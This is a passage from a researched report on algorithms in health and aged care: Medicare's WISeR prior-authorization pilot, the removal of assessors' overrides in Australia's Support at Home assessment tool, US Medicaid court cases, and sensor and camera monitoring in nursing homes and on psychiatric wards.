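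That suggests it would be sensible for software to approve the easy cases and clinicians to decide the rest. This would be fairly safe for patients, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive anyone of care. Insurers already approve more than 92% of requests in full. Speed is a much weaker reason for using a prediction to decide when somebody's care should end.

### WISeR

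The US government is testing a similar approach in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS chose one technology company for each state to review requests for services it considers prone to waste or fraud, including nerve-stimulator implants, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

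Spending on skin substitutes shows why CMS wanted more control. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion Medicare spent on the services WISeR covers. WISeR exempts emergency care.

A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays. The companies may use AI to assess the request against existing coverage rules, but only a licensed clinician may recommend not paying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

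The companies earn a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS can reduce their pay for poor quality, and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The appeal safeguard may be weak. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on about two refusals in 100. It would also lose its fee if a doctor successfully resubmitted the request, so the incentive to refuse is limited but still present.

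Results so far are patchy. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that in Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at the first step. They were evidently not just signing refusals, at least in that state and period, but the first step held up many requests that they then approved.

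Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed even the extended date for opening its online portal. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review.

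Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and contain reports of patient harm. Cohen was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued for the records. Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters to the companies do not establish that anybody lost necessary care. The most detailed account of delays is a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Cantwell’s office, which opposes the programme. The hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

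These accounts lack much of the information needed to settle the argument. In a June letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026), lawmakers asked CMS for waiting times, approval and dismissal figures, and appeal rates in each state. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled, and the programme continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

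### Whether a signature is enough

Several laws are now meant to keep a clinician in charge. Since January 2024, a Medicare rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare where traditional Medicare has set full criteria. Insurers must also consider each patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a physician or other suitably qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS added in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to assist, but can't end coverage based only on a predicted length of stay and must reassess the patient first.

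California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires AI used in these reviews to consider the individual's clinical circumstances, not only group data. It forbids the tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves that decision to a licensed physician or another competent professional. Texas followed in 2025 by banning automated systems from making any part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal rules override them, or to the many employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds.

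These rules might not have helped the woman with the broken hip. They stop an insurer from ending coverage on day 17 because software predicted 17 days, without anyone reviewing the case, but a doctor did review hers. He could have read her notes for two minutes, seen that she was walking, and agreed with the date already on the file. Formally, he would have considered her individual circumstances. Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting this, but someone would have to prove that he had not used his own judgement, and his signature suggests that he had.

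Reports about the insurer Cigna show how little review a doctor's signature can involve. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, and a lawsuit alleges that they rejected claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna has said that the system speeds up payment for routine services and that the reviews take place after treatment. That case is also unresolved, and a *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask for class certification.

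Regulators could check for nominal review by asking how long reviewers spend on each case, how many cases each handles in a day, and how often they approve care that a coordinator or a tool has marked for refusal. The Texas results from WISeR are a rough version of that last measure. For nursing-home stays, regulators could also compare the dates coverage ended with the dates the software predicted. Good predictions should produce some agreement, but patients recover unevenly, so if doctors almost never depart from the predicted date, they are probably not deciding when coverage ends.

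The Medicare rule and the laws in California, Texas and Arizona do not limit how many refusals an insurer's doctor may sign in an hour. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would take reviewers' workload into account.

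## A government algorithm that sets home-care funding in Australia

In Australia, software calculates how much public money each older person gets for help at home, and the law doesn't let the official who signs the decision change the amount. American laws on insurers' software, by contrast, try to keep a clinician in charge of refusals. Internal papers, Senate hearings and an ombudsman's investigation describe how the Australian government took away qualified staff's power to override the software. Governments rarely leave such a clear record of this kind of change.

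The programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 alongside a new Aged Care Act. It pays for services such as personal care, cleaning and meal preparation so that people can stay out of nursing homes. Before it began, a specialist assessor gathered information about the person and used clinical judgement to approve a package of care, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. By 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

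### From the interview to the budget

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire with two algorithms behind it. A decision takes six steps:

1. Interview. An assessor asks the older person about daily life, health and the help they already have. This can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place by phone.
2. Instruments. The assessor uses as many as necessary of 11 validated tests, meaning tests that researchers have checked against the thing they are supposed to measure. They include tests of mobility and memory and a depression scale.
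3. Funding level. The first algorithm turns the answers into one of eight levels, each with its own budget, or finds the person ineligible or suited to a more basic programme. It looks at what the person can do, then at how well their needs are already met, then at "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities.
4. Priority. The second algorithm decides how urgent the case is, which affects how long the person waits.
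5. Decision. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services, checks the assessment and issues the decision.
6. Support plan. The assessor works out with the older person how to use the funding.

Assessors can also type notes, but these do not affect the funding level or the priority. Suppose a man with motor neurone disease can still walk with a frame, and the assessor writes that he will probably lose this ability within months. His current mobility counts towards his funding level, but the forecast does so only if a scored question covers it. Officials told the Senate that the notes still help the assessor write the support plan, but that plan has to fit a budget the algorithm has already set.

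The department describes the tool as rule-based, not as AI, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm". That is mostly fair, but it leaves out the compounding factors, which an official explains in an October 2025 email are regression equations. The email is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom-of-information law. Regression equations estimate a result from several factors at once, usually with weights fitted to data, and the department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. The tool therefore seems to be part points table and part simple statistical model. The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, include the first two layers but not the equations.

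Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis from April 2026, gives annual budgets from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, or roughly one to four hours of help a week if an hour costs A$100.

A mistake about priority can temporarily cost a person even more. Under the rules in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025), people in the urgent category always get full funding, while others may start on 60%. A woman at level 8 whose urgency the algorithm underrates could therefore receive about A$46,900 a year, about A$31,200 less than an urgent patient at the same level, until the interim arrangement ends. She may already have waited months for that reduced funding.

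### How assessors lost the override

Accounts of when the override disappeared differ by more than a year, mainly because they refer to different events.

Work on the tool began in 2020. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that assessors could override the result during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. In a national trial in 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments in three months.

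The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the data from the national trial for the department. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly setting anyone's funding. Taylor Fry noted that a human might still make the final funding decision, and called this an important limitation of its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that human. It also advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a while without affecting anyone's money.

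The trial collected little data from some of the assessment tools. The depression scale and two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3% of people in the trial, or at most 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

Officials told the Senate that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. They also said an algorithm had always been part of the plan, but using one did not require removing the override, since an algorithm can recommend a funding level that a person can then change.

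Assessors did not get their instructions until 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, when the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. The manual limited overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors were not to use an override to move somebody from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department called this a clarification, but it wrote in its talking points that the permitted circumstances were "now limited", and one of the questions it prepared answers for began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

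The department's legal reason was section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets the criteria for each level. It reads these criteria as so prescriptive that nobody may recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the one the tool assigns. The override button remained in the software for the permitted cases. The department said it would monitor the button's use and raise any departures from the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

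Before the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to end the override. The manual told assessors to stop using it on 31 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 November. The override still exists in a narrow sense, because assessors can use it to recommend a nursing home.

### What the delegate decides

At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that they provide a check on the assessment. She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

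This task matters because a wrong answer about whether someone can get out of bed could move them down a level. But the delegate can only decide how the person is described, not how much help someone who fits that description should get. Lee, Lee and Mutlu would call the tool an arbiter, like the software that refused bank loans and left staff to explain why. By law the delegate still decides the level, which matters most to the family, but in practice she has no control over it.

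Assessors keep some influence through the answers they enter. One might record that a woman can dress herself, because she managed it that morning, while another might record that she needs help, because it took her 40 minutes. The algorithm treats identical answers the same way, but assessors can still describe the same person differently. Some of their old discretion has therefore moved from the final decision to the assessment, where it is harder to see. Assessors who disagree with the outcome can no longer record an override, and anyone who learns which answers raise the funding level has a reason to choose them.

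### Complaints and reviews

Complaints began soon after the launch. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and rising prices among the problems that too often speed up older people's decline. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

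These are good reasons to investigate, but they cannot show how often the tool is wrong. Providers hear from clients who got too little funding but rarely from those who got too much. Providers also earn more when clients have larger budgets.

An older person who disagrees with the decision, or their registered supporter, has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for a review. By about April 2026 the department had registered around 800 requests under the new Act. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests had risen nearly sixfold.

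The Medical Republic reported these outcomes from the Senate hearing. They do not show the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not typical of everyone assessed. Insurers' reversal rates have a similar limitation. About 620 requests were also still unfinished, and their results could differ from those of the first 181.

The outcome of a review does not show whether the tool works. A reviewer who applies the same Rules can change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer, so some of the 24 changed decisions could involve an algorithm that worked as designed. If every answer was correct but the resulting level is still too low for the person's needs, the reviewer may have to affirm it, so some of the 157 unchanged decisions could be clinically wrong.

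The right to ask for a review is also narrow. If a daughter organises her mother's care but is not a registered supporter, the request has to come from her mother, who may have dementia. Families also often don't know the reasoning behind the result, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with it.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare objected at the time, in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), that he was not examining the tool itself. This narrower scope affected what he could conclude.

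In a 104-page report of 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He called the tool a "technological black box" because public information did not adequately explain how it turned answers into results.

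The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could therefore scrutinise it. A regression equation is easy to inspect for anyone who has it, but a family without it can no more check the result than if the tool were a neural network. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the launch. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. That would be a good test of the publication, because an adviser who can enter a person's recorded answers and get the same level can also change one answer at a time to find out which ones are worth disputing.

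Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government system that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, published business rules and a way to seek review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department's oversight of the people using the tool was also weak. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, or ensured that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts. This weakens one of the department's main defences, because if good results depend on skilled assessors entering accurate answers, the department needs to know that its assessors are qualified.

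The department responded to criticism of its testing by citing the 22,000 assessments in the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, says officials confirmed to the Senate that the current algorithm had no live trial before it went into use. These statements are compatible, because the department had plenty of data for building an algorithm, but past assessments don't show what happens to people when the algorithm's result is final.

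Anderson's bluntest criticism, quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, was that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had designed, and might still not understand them. He recommended changing the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

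He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence that the system was hard to understand and impossible for assessors to correct, but much weaker evidence of how many people got the wrong amount. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite high needs. The case shows how serious a disputed result can be, but not how common such results are.

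The April analysis argues that the best way to build such a tool is to record what care people at each level of need receive and check whether it produces good outcomes. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. The 11 tests in the tool are validated, but evidence that a test measures mobility well does not establish that it can set a budget well.

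### Changes in 2026

The government first responded by changing the process around the algorithm. From 29 June 2026, delegates could send a finalised assessment back to the assessor to correct or complete, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Before that, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it. The delegate can now see both the original and revised results.

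This helps a person whose assessor forgot to record a fall, but not someone whose answers were right the first time. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called it a "potential workaround" that spared the department from admitting there was a problem. A delegate who thinks a level is too low cannot say so, which gives her an incentive to return the assessment and see whether revised answers produce a higher one. This catches omissions, but a delegate can also use it dishonestly to override the algorithm without recording her disagreement, and the false answers could later feed into revisions of the algorithm.

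In July the government announced a procedure for assessors to refer to the department any results they believe are wrong. Officials who have not met the older person then decide. Anderson doubted that the procedure was enough.

HelloCare (2026) reported in June that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities and had created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. This probably helps them sooner than a new algorithm would. But a person with an equally aggressive, less well-known disease would get the same help only if someone in government noticed that disease too. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have dealt with either case on the day of the assessment.

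The Senate has pushed for that override. In June, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would let assessors override a result that understates a person's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July despite opposition from the governing Labor party (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Labor has a majority in the lower house, and the bill has not become law. In August, the Senate went further and backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool (Australian Greens, 2026, *Labor humiliation*). The motion did not change the law.

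In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on Support at Home in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. The committee also wanted a review of what older people must pay towards their services (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026).

The routes for correcting a result compare as follows:

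| Route | Who can change the result | What it can correct | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned assessment | The assessor, by changing answers | Wrong or missing answers | Available since 29 June |
| Internal review | The department | Decisions that do not follow the Rules | Available for 28 days after notice |
| Referral by an assessor | The department | Some complex cases | Announced in July |
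| Exceptional-circumstances review | A reviewer | Results in exceptional cases | Expected in January 2027 |
| Override bill | The assessor | Results that understate need or priority | Passed by the Senate, not law |

The January route could meet one of the six conditions for contesting a decision: a reviewer who can change the result. How much it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. If the tool is slightly too strict with thousands of fairly ordinary people, they may all fail to qualify. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, with findings due in the first half of 2027.

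### The government's case for consistency

The department has a serious argument for taking discretion away. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of packages nationally were at level 4, the highest under that system, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60%. Some regions have older or sicker populations, but need alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. People in stricter regions had no practical way to contest the difference, because nobody would have told them that similar people elsewhere got more.

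Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old system as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This evidence is weaker, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a care worker or are saving for an emergency.

When the budget is limited, giving one person too much leaves less for others. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each needs A$40,000 a year and the total budget is A$4 million. Assessors working alone get 50 right, give 25 people A$10,000 too much and give 25 people A$10,000 too little. An algorithm gets 90 right and gives the other ten, who share an uncommon illness, A$10,000 too little. If assessors can override the algorithm, careful ones correct the funding for eight of those ten. Generous ones correct the same eight but also give an extra A$10,000 each to 20 people who don't need it.

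| | Too little | Too much | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 25 | 25 | A$4.00 million |
| Algorithm alone | 10 | 0 | A$3.90 million |
| Algorithm with careful overrides | 2 | 0 | A$3.98 million |
| Algorithm with generous overrides | 2 | 20 | A$4.18 million |

In this example, the algorithm alone does better than the assessors alone, and careful overrides improve on both. Generous overrides cost A$180,000 more than the budget, enough to fund four or five people who would now have to wait. The government fears generous overrides (the last row), while its critics expect careful ones (the third row). The example can't show which is more realistic, because that depends on how assessors behave when they can see the algorithm's result. The old regional differences are some reason for worry, although assessors then had no common starting point.

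The example also shows that consistency is fair only if the tool records the differences that matter. All ten people whom the algorithm underfunds have the same illness, and it will underfund the next person with that illness too. Human assessors' errors vary, so the next assessment may correct a mistake, but an algorithm repeats its error until somebody changes the algorithm.

A government could allow overrides and still limit the cost by requiring written reasons and a second clinician's agreement, letting assessors lower a level as well as raise it, and publishing how often each organisation departs from the tool. A region that raised 60% of results would then stand out within weeks. Independent clinicians would still have to examine a sample of cases, because the override rate alone doesn't show whether assessors are being careful or generous. The department could also use a record of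 overrides to find where its algorithm fails. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

The budget also seems to have been less tight than the argument assumes. Head Topics reports that, according to the MP Rebekha Sharkie, the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year while people were waiting for help. Rae blamed the underspend on providers expanding more slowly than expected. If he is right, raising one person's level may still delay another's care, because both need the same few workers. But the shortage would then be of workers, and holding down assessed need would make it look smaller without adding any.

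### Arkansas and Idaho

American courts have considered similar tools in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which pays for much of the country's home care. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person received. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and assigned each group a number of hours. Many people with severe disabilities lost hours, and the nurses who visited them could not restore those hours.

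Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the new method to them, because they were likely to show that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. A trial judge struck down the rule on that ground in 2018. The courts did not rule that the algorithm was inaccurate or restore nurses' discretion. Arkansas could still adopt another tool if it followed the proper procedure, and in 2019 it switched to a different assessment with standard times for each care task.

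The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, examined the tool itself more closely. It concerned adults with developmental disabilities whose Medicaid budgets were set by a formula. Some budgets fell sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge found that the tool's results were arbitrary and that the state had built it on unreliable data, after discarding a large part of its records. He also found that people could not challenge their budgets fairly without adequate explanations, clear standards for appeals and a suitable representative, and he concluded that the state had violated their constitutional right to due process. Under a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new way to set budgets and to give people better information.

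Recipients in both states gained more from these rulings than Australians have so far gained from the Ombudsman, who can recommend changes but not order them. But neither court required what Anderson recommends, that a professional who has assessed the person be able to replace the algorithm's result. The Arkansas ruling would also be of limited use in Australia, where most of the method is already in the Rules. However, the government left the equations out of the Rules and published information about the algorithm only after 11 months of using it to set people's budgets.

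The Idaho case is the closer precedent for the scrutiny Australia still lacks. The judge there examined the data behind the formula and asked whether a person could realistically appeal against its result. Australian families may need similar help with representation, since only the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review. Australians will learn how often the tool gives people too little only if the independent review examines the data as closely as the Idaho court did.

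## Monitoring and care planning for nursing-home residents and psychiatric patients

Australia's algorithm uses one assessment to set a budget that can last for months. In nursing homes and on psychiatric wards, sensors and cameras can monitor people day and night, and the decisions at stake are smaller and far more frequent, such as whether a resident gets up at 3 a.m. to look out of the window, shuts her door, or tells a carer to go away. If her movement triggers an alert, somebody comes to her room, so whoever set up the alert has helped decide whether she can be alone.

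Objecting to monitoring is also harder here than in most of health care. A hospital patient with an unwanted bed alarm usually goes home within days, but a nursing-home resident may live with one for years, and a detained psychiatric patient cannot leave. Residents and detained patients also depend on the staff they would be complaining about. Few staff work at night, so they have good reason to rely on sensors. Many residents have dementia, so someone else may decide whether to consent to the monitoring on their behalf.

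### What the tools sense

| Tool | What it senses | Who gets the result | Usual response | Resident's choice at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall and movement sensors | Leaving bed, falling, long stillness | Care staff, by alarm or tablet | Go to the room | Walking alone, pacing at night |
| Automated pain assessment | Facial movements, plus a carer's observations | The carer or nurse using the device | Look for a cause, give pain relief | Declining medicine |
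| Deterioration prediction | Vital signs, changes in behaviour | Usually a nurse | Examine, call a doctor, send to hospital | Staying put instead of going to hospital |
| Suggested care plans | Activity, sleep, eating, mood, social contact | Nurse or care coordinator | Change the resident's routine | Having a quiet day, refusing company |

Pain tools are mainly for people who can no longer describe their pain. A carer points a phone or tablet at the resident's face, and software looks for muscle movements that tend to accompany pain. The carer adds other signs, such as moaning or protecting a limb, and the software combines everything into a pain score. If a resident has advanced dementia, the score could help staff recognise pain they would otherwise mistake for agitation. But a grimace can also come from fear, and Parkinson's disease can stiffen a face so much that pain hardly shows. If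 a resident can still speak and says he is fine, a high score gives staff a reason to doubt him. Staff may also be unable to correct the score, a problem that some nurses in the National Nurses United survey reported with devices of this kind.

A deterioration warning may let a nurse treat an infection before it becomes an emergency. In a nursing home, it can also prompt phone calls that lead to a resident being hospitalized against her stated wishes.

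The most relevant trial evidence on falls comes from hospitals. In the Melbourne trial, reducing the use of alarms did not increase falls by more than the agreed margin. The trial did not test sensor networks in nursing homes, where residents differ from hospital patients and stay much longer. Still, its result means that a home can't assume an alarm prevents falls just because staff respond to it.

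### How care staff adapt the sensors

*Caregivers' Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (Chang and Wang, 2026) reports a six-month study of two homes, one urban and one rural, as they introduced motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers, bed-exit alarms and microphones. Chang shadowed staff, and the two researchers interviewed 30 frontline care workers. The software was meant to distinguish routine movement from danger. It sent alerts to tablets and calculated risk scores to inform care decisions.

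Staff frequently changed the monitoring settings. One care worker lengthened the interval between motion alerts from 15 to 30 minutes during breakfast and bathing, when colleagues were already present. Another spent two nights recalibrating a pressure mat because a resident's Parkinson's tremor kept setting it off. Staff often suspended bed-exit alarms for residents who wandered at night and checked on them in person, since pacing could be a resident's way of coping. Day and night staff argued for weeks over whether to prioritize preventing falls or protecting sleep, then agreed on different settings for each shift. When one care worker objected to letting a computer influence how many visits a resident got, the team decided to keep the system's recommendations out of its care logs.

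Some of this authority was informal. One care worker switched off a voice alert because it made a resident uneasy, but worried that someone would notice and ask about it. She could control the alert in practice but had no clear formal right to do so, the reverse of the Australian delegate's position. Authority also varied with seniority. Experienced staff could turn a recurring problem into a new rule for the whole shift, while junior staff more often made up for the system's faults with extra manual checks.

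Residents had some influence, mostly through staff. The homes' shared rules required at least a verbal agreement before installation, and residents could decline the decorated versions of the fall pendants. But when one resident covered a sensor with a scarf and said the bedroom was private, a care worker moved the sensor to a corner of the ceiling and made it less conspicuous. A woman with dementia kept trying to unplug a motion sensor because she thought its blinking light meant it was faulty. A care worker put frosted tape over the light, and the woman then walked past without comment. These changes probably spared both residents distress, but they also made the monitoring easier to forget. Staff also taught new colleagues to describe the system as a way of noticing small changes early, not as a monitoring tool. A resident who hears that description may not realise that she has agreed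 to be monitored.

Most homes probably give staff less room to adapt than these two did. Both were nationally recognised demonstration sites with engineers on hand to alter the devices, and managers said they required care workers to have college degrees. The researchers found the homes through a company that makes sensing technology, and they did not interview residents. One home had a graph showing a decline in its fall rate, but without similar homes for comparison, it is not evidence that the sensors caused the decline.

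### Who agrees when a resident cannot

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025) tells hospital staff to ask patients for consent whenever they have the capacity to decide. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask someone who holds a lasting power of attorney for the patient or a welfare deputy appointed by a court. For a child, they can ask a person with parental responsibility. In England, being a relative does not by itself give someone the power to consent for an adult. If nobody has this legal power, staff must follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests, involving family, carers or an advocate as appropriate. They must reassess the patient's capacity when the patient's condition changes, and seek the patient's own consent if capacity returns.

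These principles cover mental health wards, but they draw on the Mental Capacity Act, which also applies in nursing homes. Under the Act, an unwise choice does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

A tool that runs all day is hard to fit into these rules. A woman with dementia may understand at breakfast that a sensor will call staff if she gets up, but no longer understand it by evening. A form signed on the day she moved in doesn't reflect that change. The relative who signs may also want something different from what she wants. Her son may find the alarm reassuring because he worries about her falling, even though it interrupts her. He may be right about the danger, but the decision should be based on what is best for her. If she keeps pulling the sensor off the wall, that is evidence of her wishes even when she can't legally give or refuse consent.

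### Suggested care plans and future wishes

Software that suggests care plans also raises the question of whose judgement counts. For *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 Dutch professionals, including 13 nurses, about two imaginary dashboards. One gathered data from devices in an older person's home and coloured the data red, orange or green by urgency. The other also predicted emergencies such as falls and recommended actions, for example encouraging a client to move more after an inactive period.

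The professionals saw both opportunities and risks in using AI to spot needs early, choose care, share decisions with clients and manage workload. Their conditions for responsible use included regularly discussing what data to collect, tailoring the system to clients as well as caregivers, and guarding against bias and narrow perspectives. A dashboard that flags inactivity would flag both a client who is falling ill and one who has spent the week reading, and the client who was reading would have to justify being left alone.

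These are informed expectations, not observations of a tool in use. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees had a formal role in promoting digital technology at their organisations, and none were clients. The interviews were part of a project to develop a simpler dashboard of this kind.

Advance care planning lets people record what care they would want if they became unable to decide. Relatives and doctors then have to interpret those wishes, often in a crisis. Researchers have built prototype AI agents meant to represent the person's values at that point. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on earlier studies of these prototypes and of AI suggestions for peer supporters, who use their own experience of mental illness to help others. In the planning study, participants asked whether the agent would make their decision or the right decision, and they were wary of agents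 that seemed to improve on what they had said. In the peer-support study, participants welcomed prompts that eased their work, but very directive suggestions risked shifting responsibility away from the supporter.

Sim and Choo argue that an AI system can gain authority from how people perceive it, even if nobody has formally given it any. A daughter might find it hard to contradict an AI's fluent answer on behalf of her unconscious father, even though she knew him and the software has only a record of what he said. A more limited agent that repeats his recorded wishes could ease her burden while leaving the judgement to her. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a short position paper with no sample of its own, so it needs testing with families facing real decisions.

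Much of this adoption is at an early stage. Engineers were still modifying the Chinese sensors, the Dutch dashboards were hypothetical, and the planning agents were prototypes. But contactless monitoring has been widespread on English psychiatric wards since at least 2018, according to the *Brief guide* (2025) from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England.

### Oxevision on English psychiatric wards

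The most heated dispute is about Oxevision, which monitors patients in their rooms with an infrared sensor and camera. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed both itself and the product LIO in 2025. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it.

Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a demonstration in which a screen shows patients' beds in green, yellow or red, depending on the alert. When staff select a patient to measure pulse and breathing rate, a 15-second video opens. Oxehealth says in *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely* that ward staff can see clear video only while taking these measurements. The camera can therefore replace some of the night-time checks that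 wake patients, though the company says it should not replace nurses or conversation.

Patients' strongest objections concern consent. Channel 4 News interviewed a mental health worker under the name Loretta. She had raised concerns about the system at work and was later detained as a patient. She said staff used it on her even though she had refused, and that she dragged her mattress into the shower room to get away from the camera. Sophie Alderman, who died in an Essex hospital in 2022, had an illness that made her afraid of being spied on. Her mother believes the system added to her paranoia.

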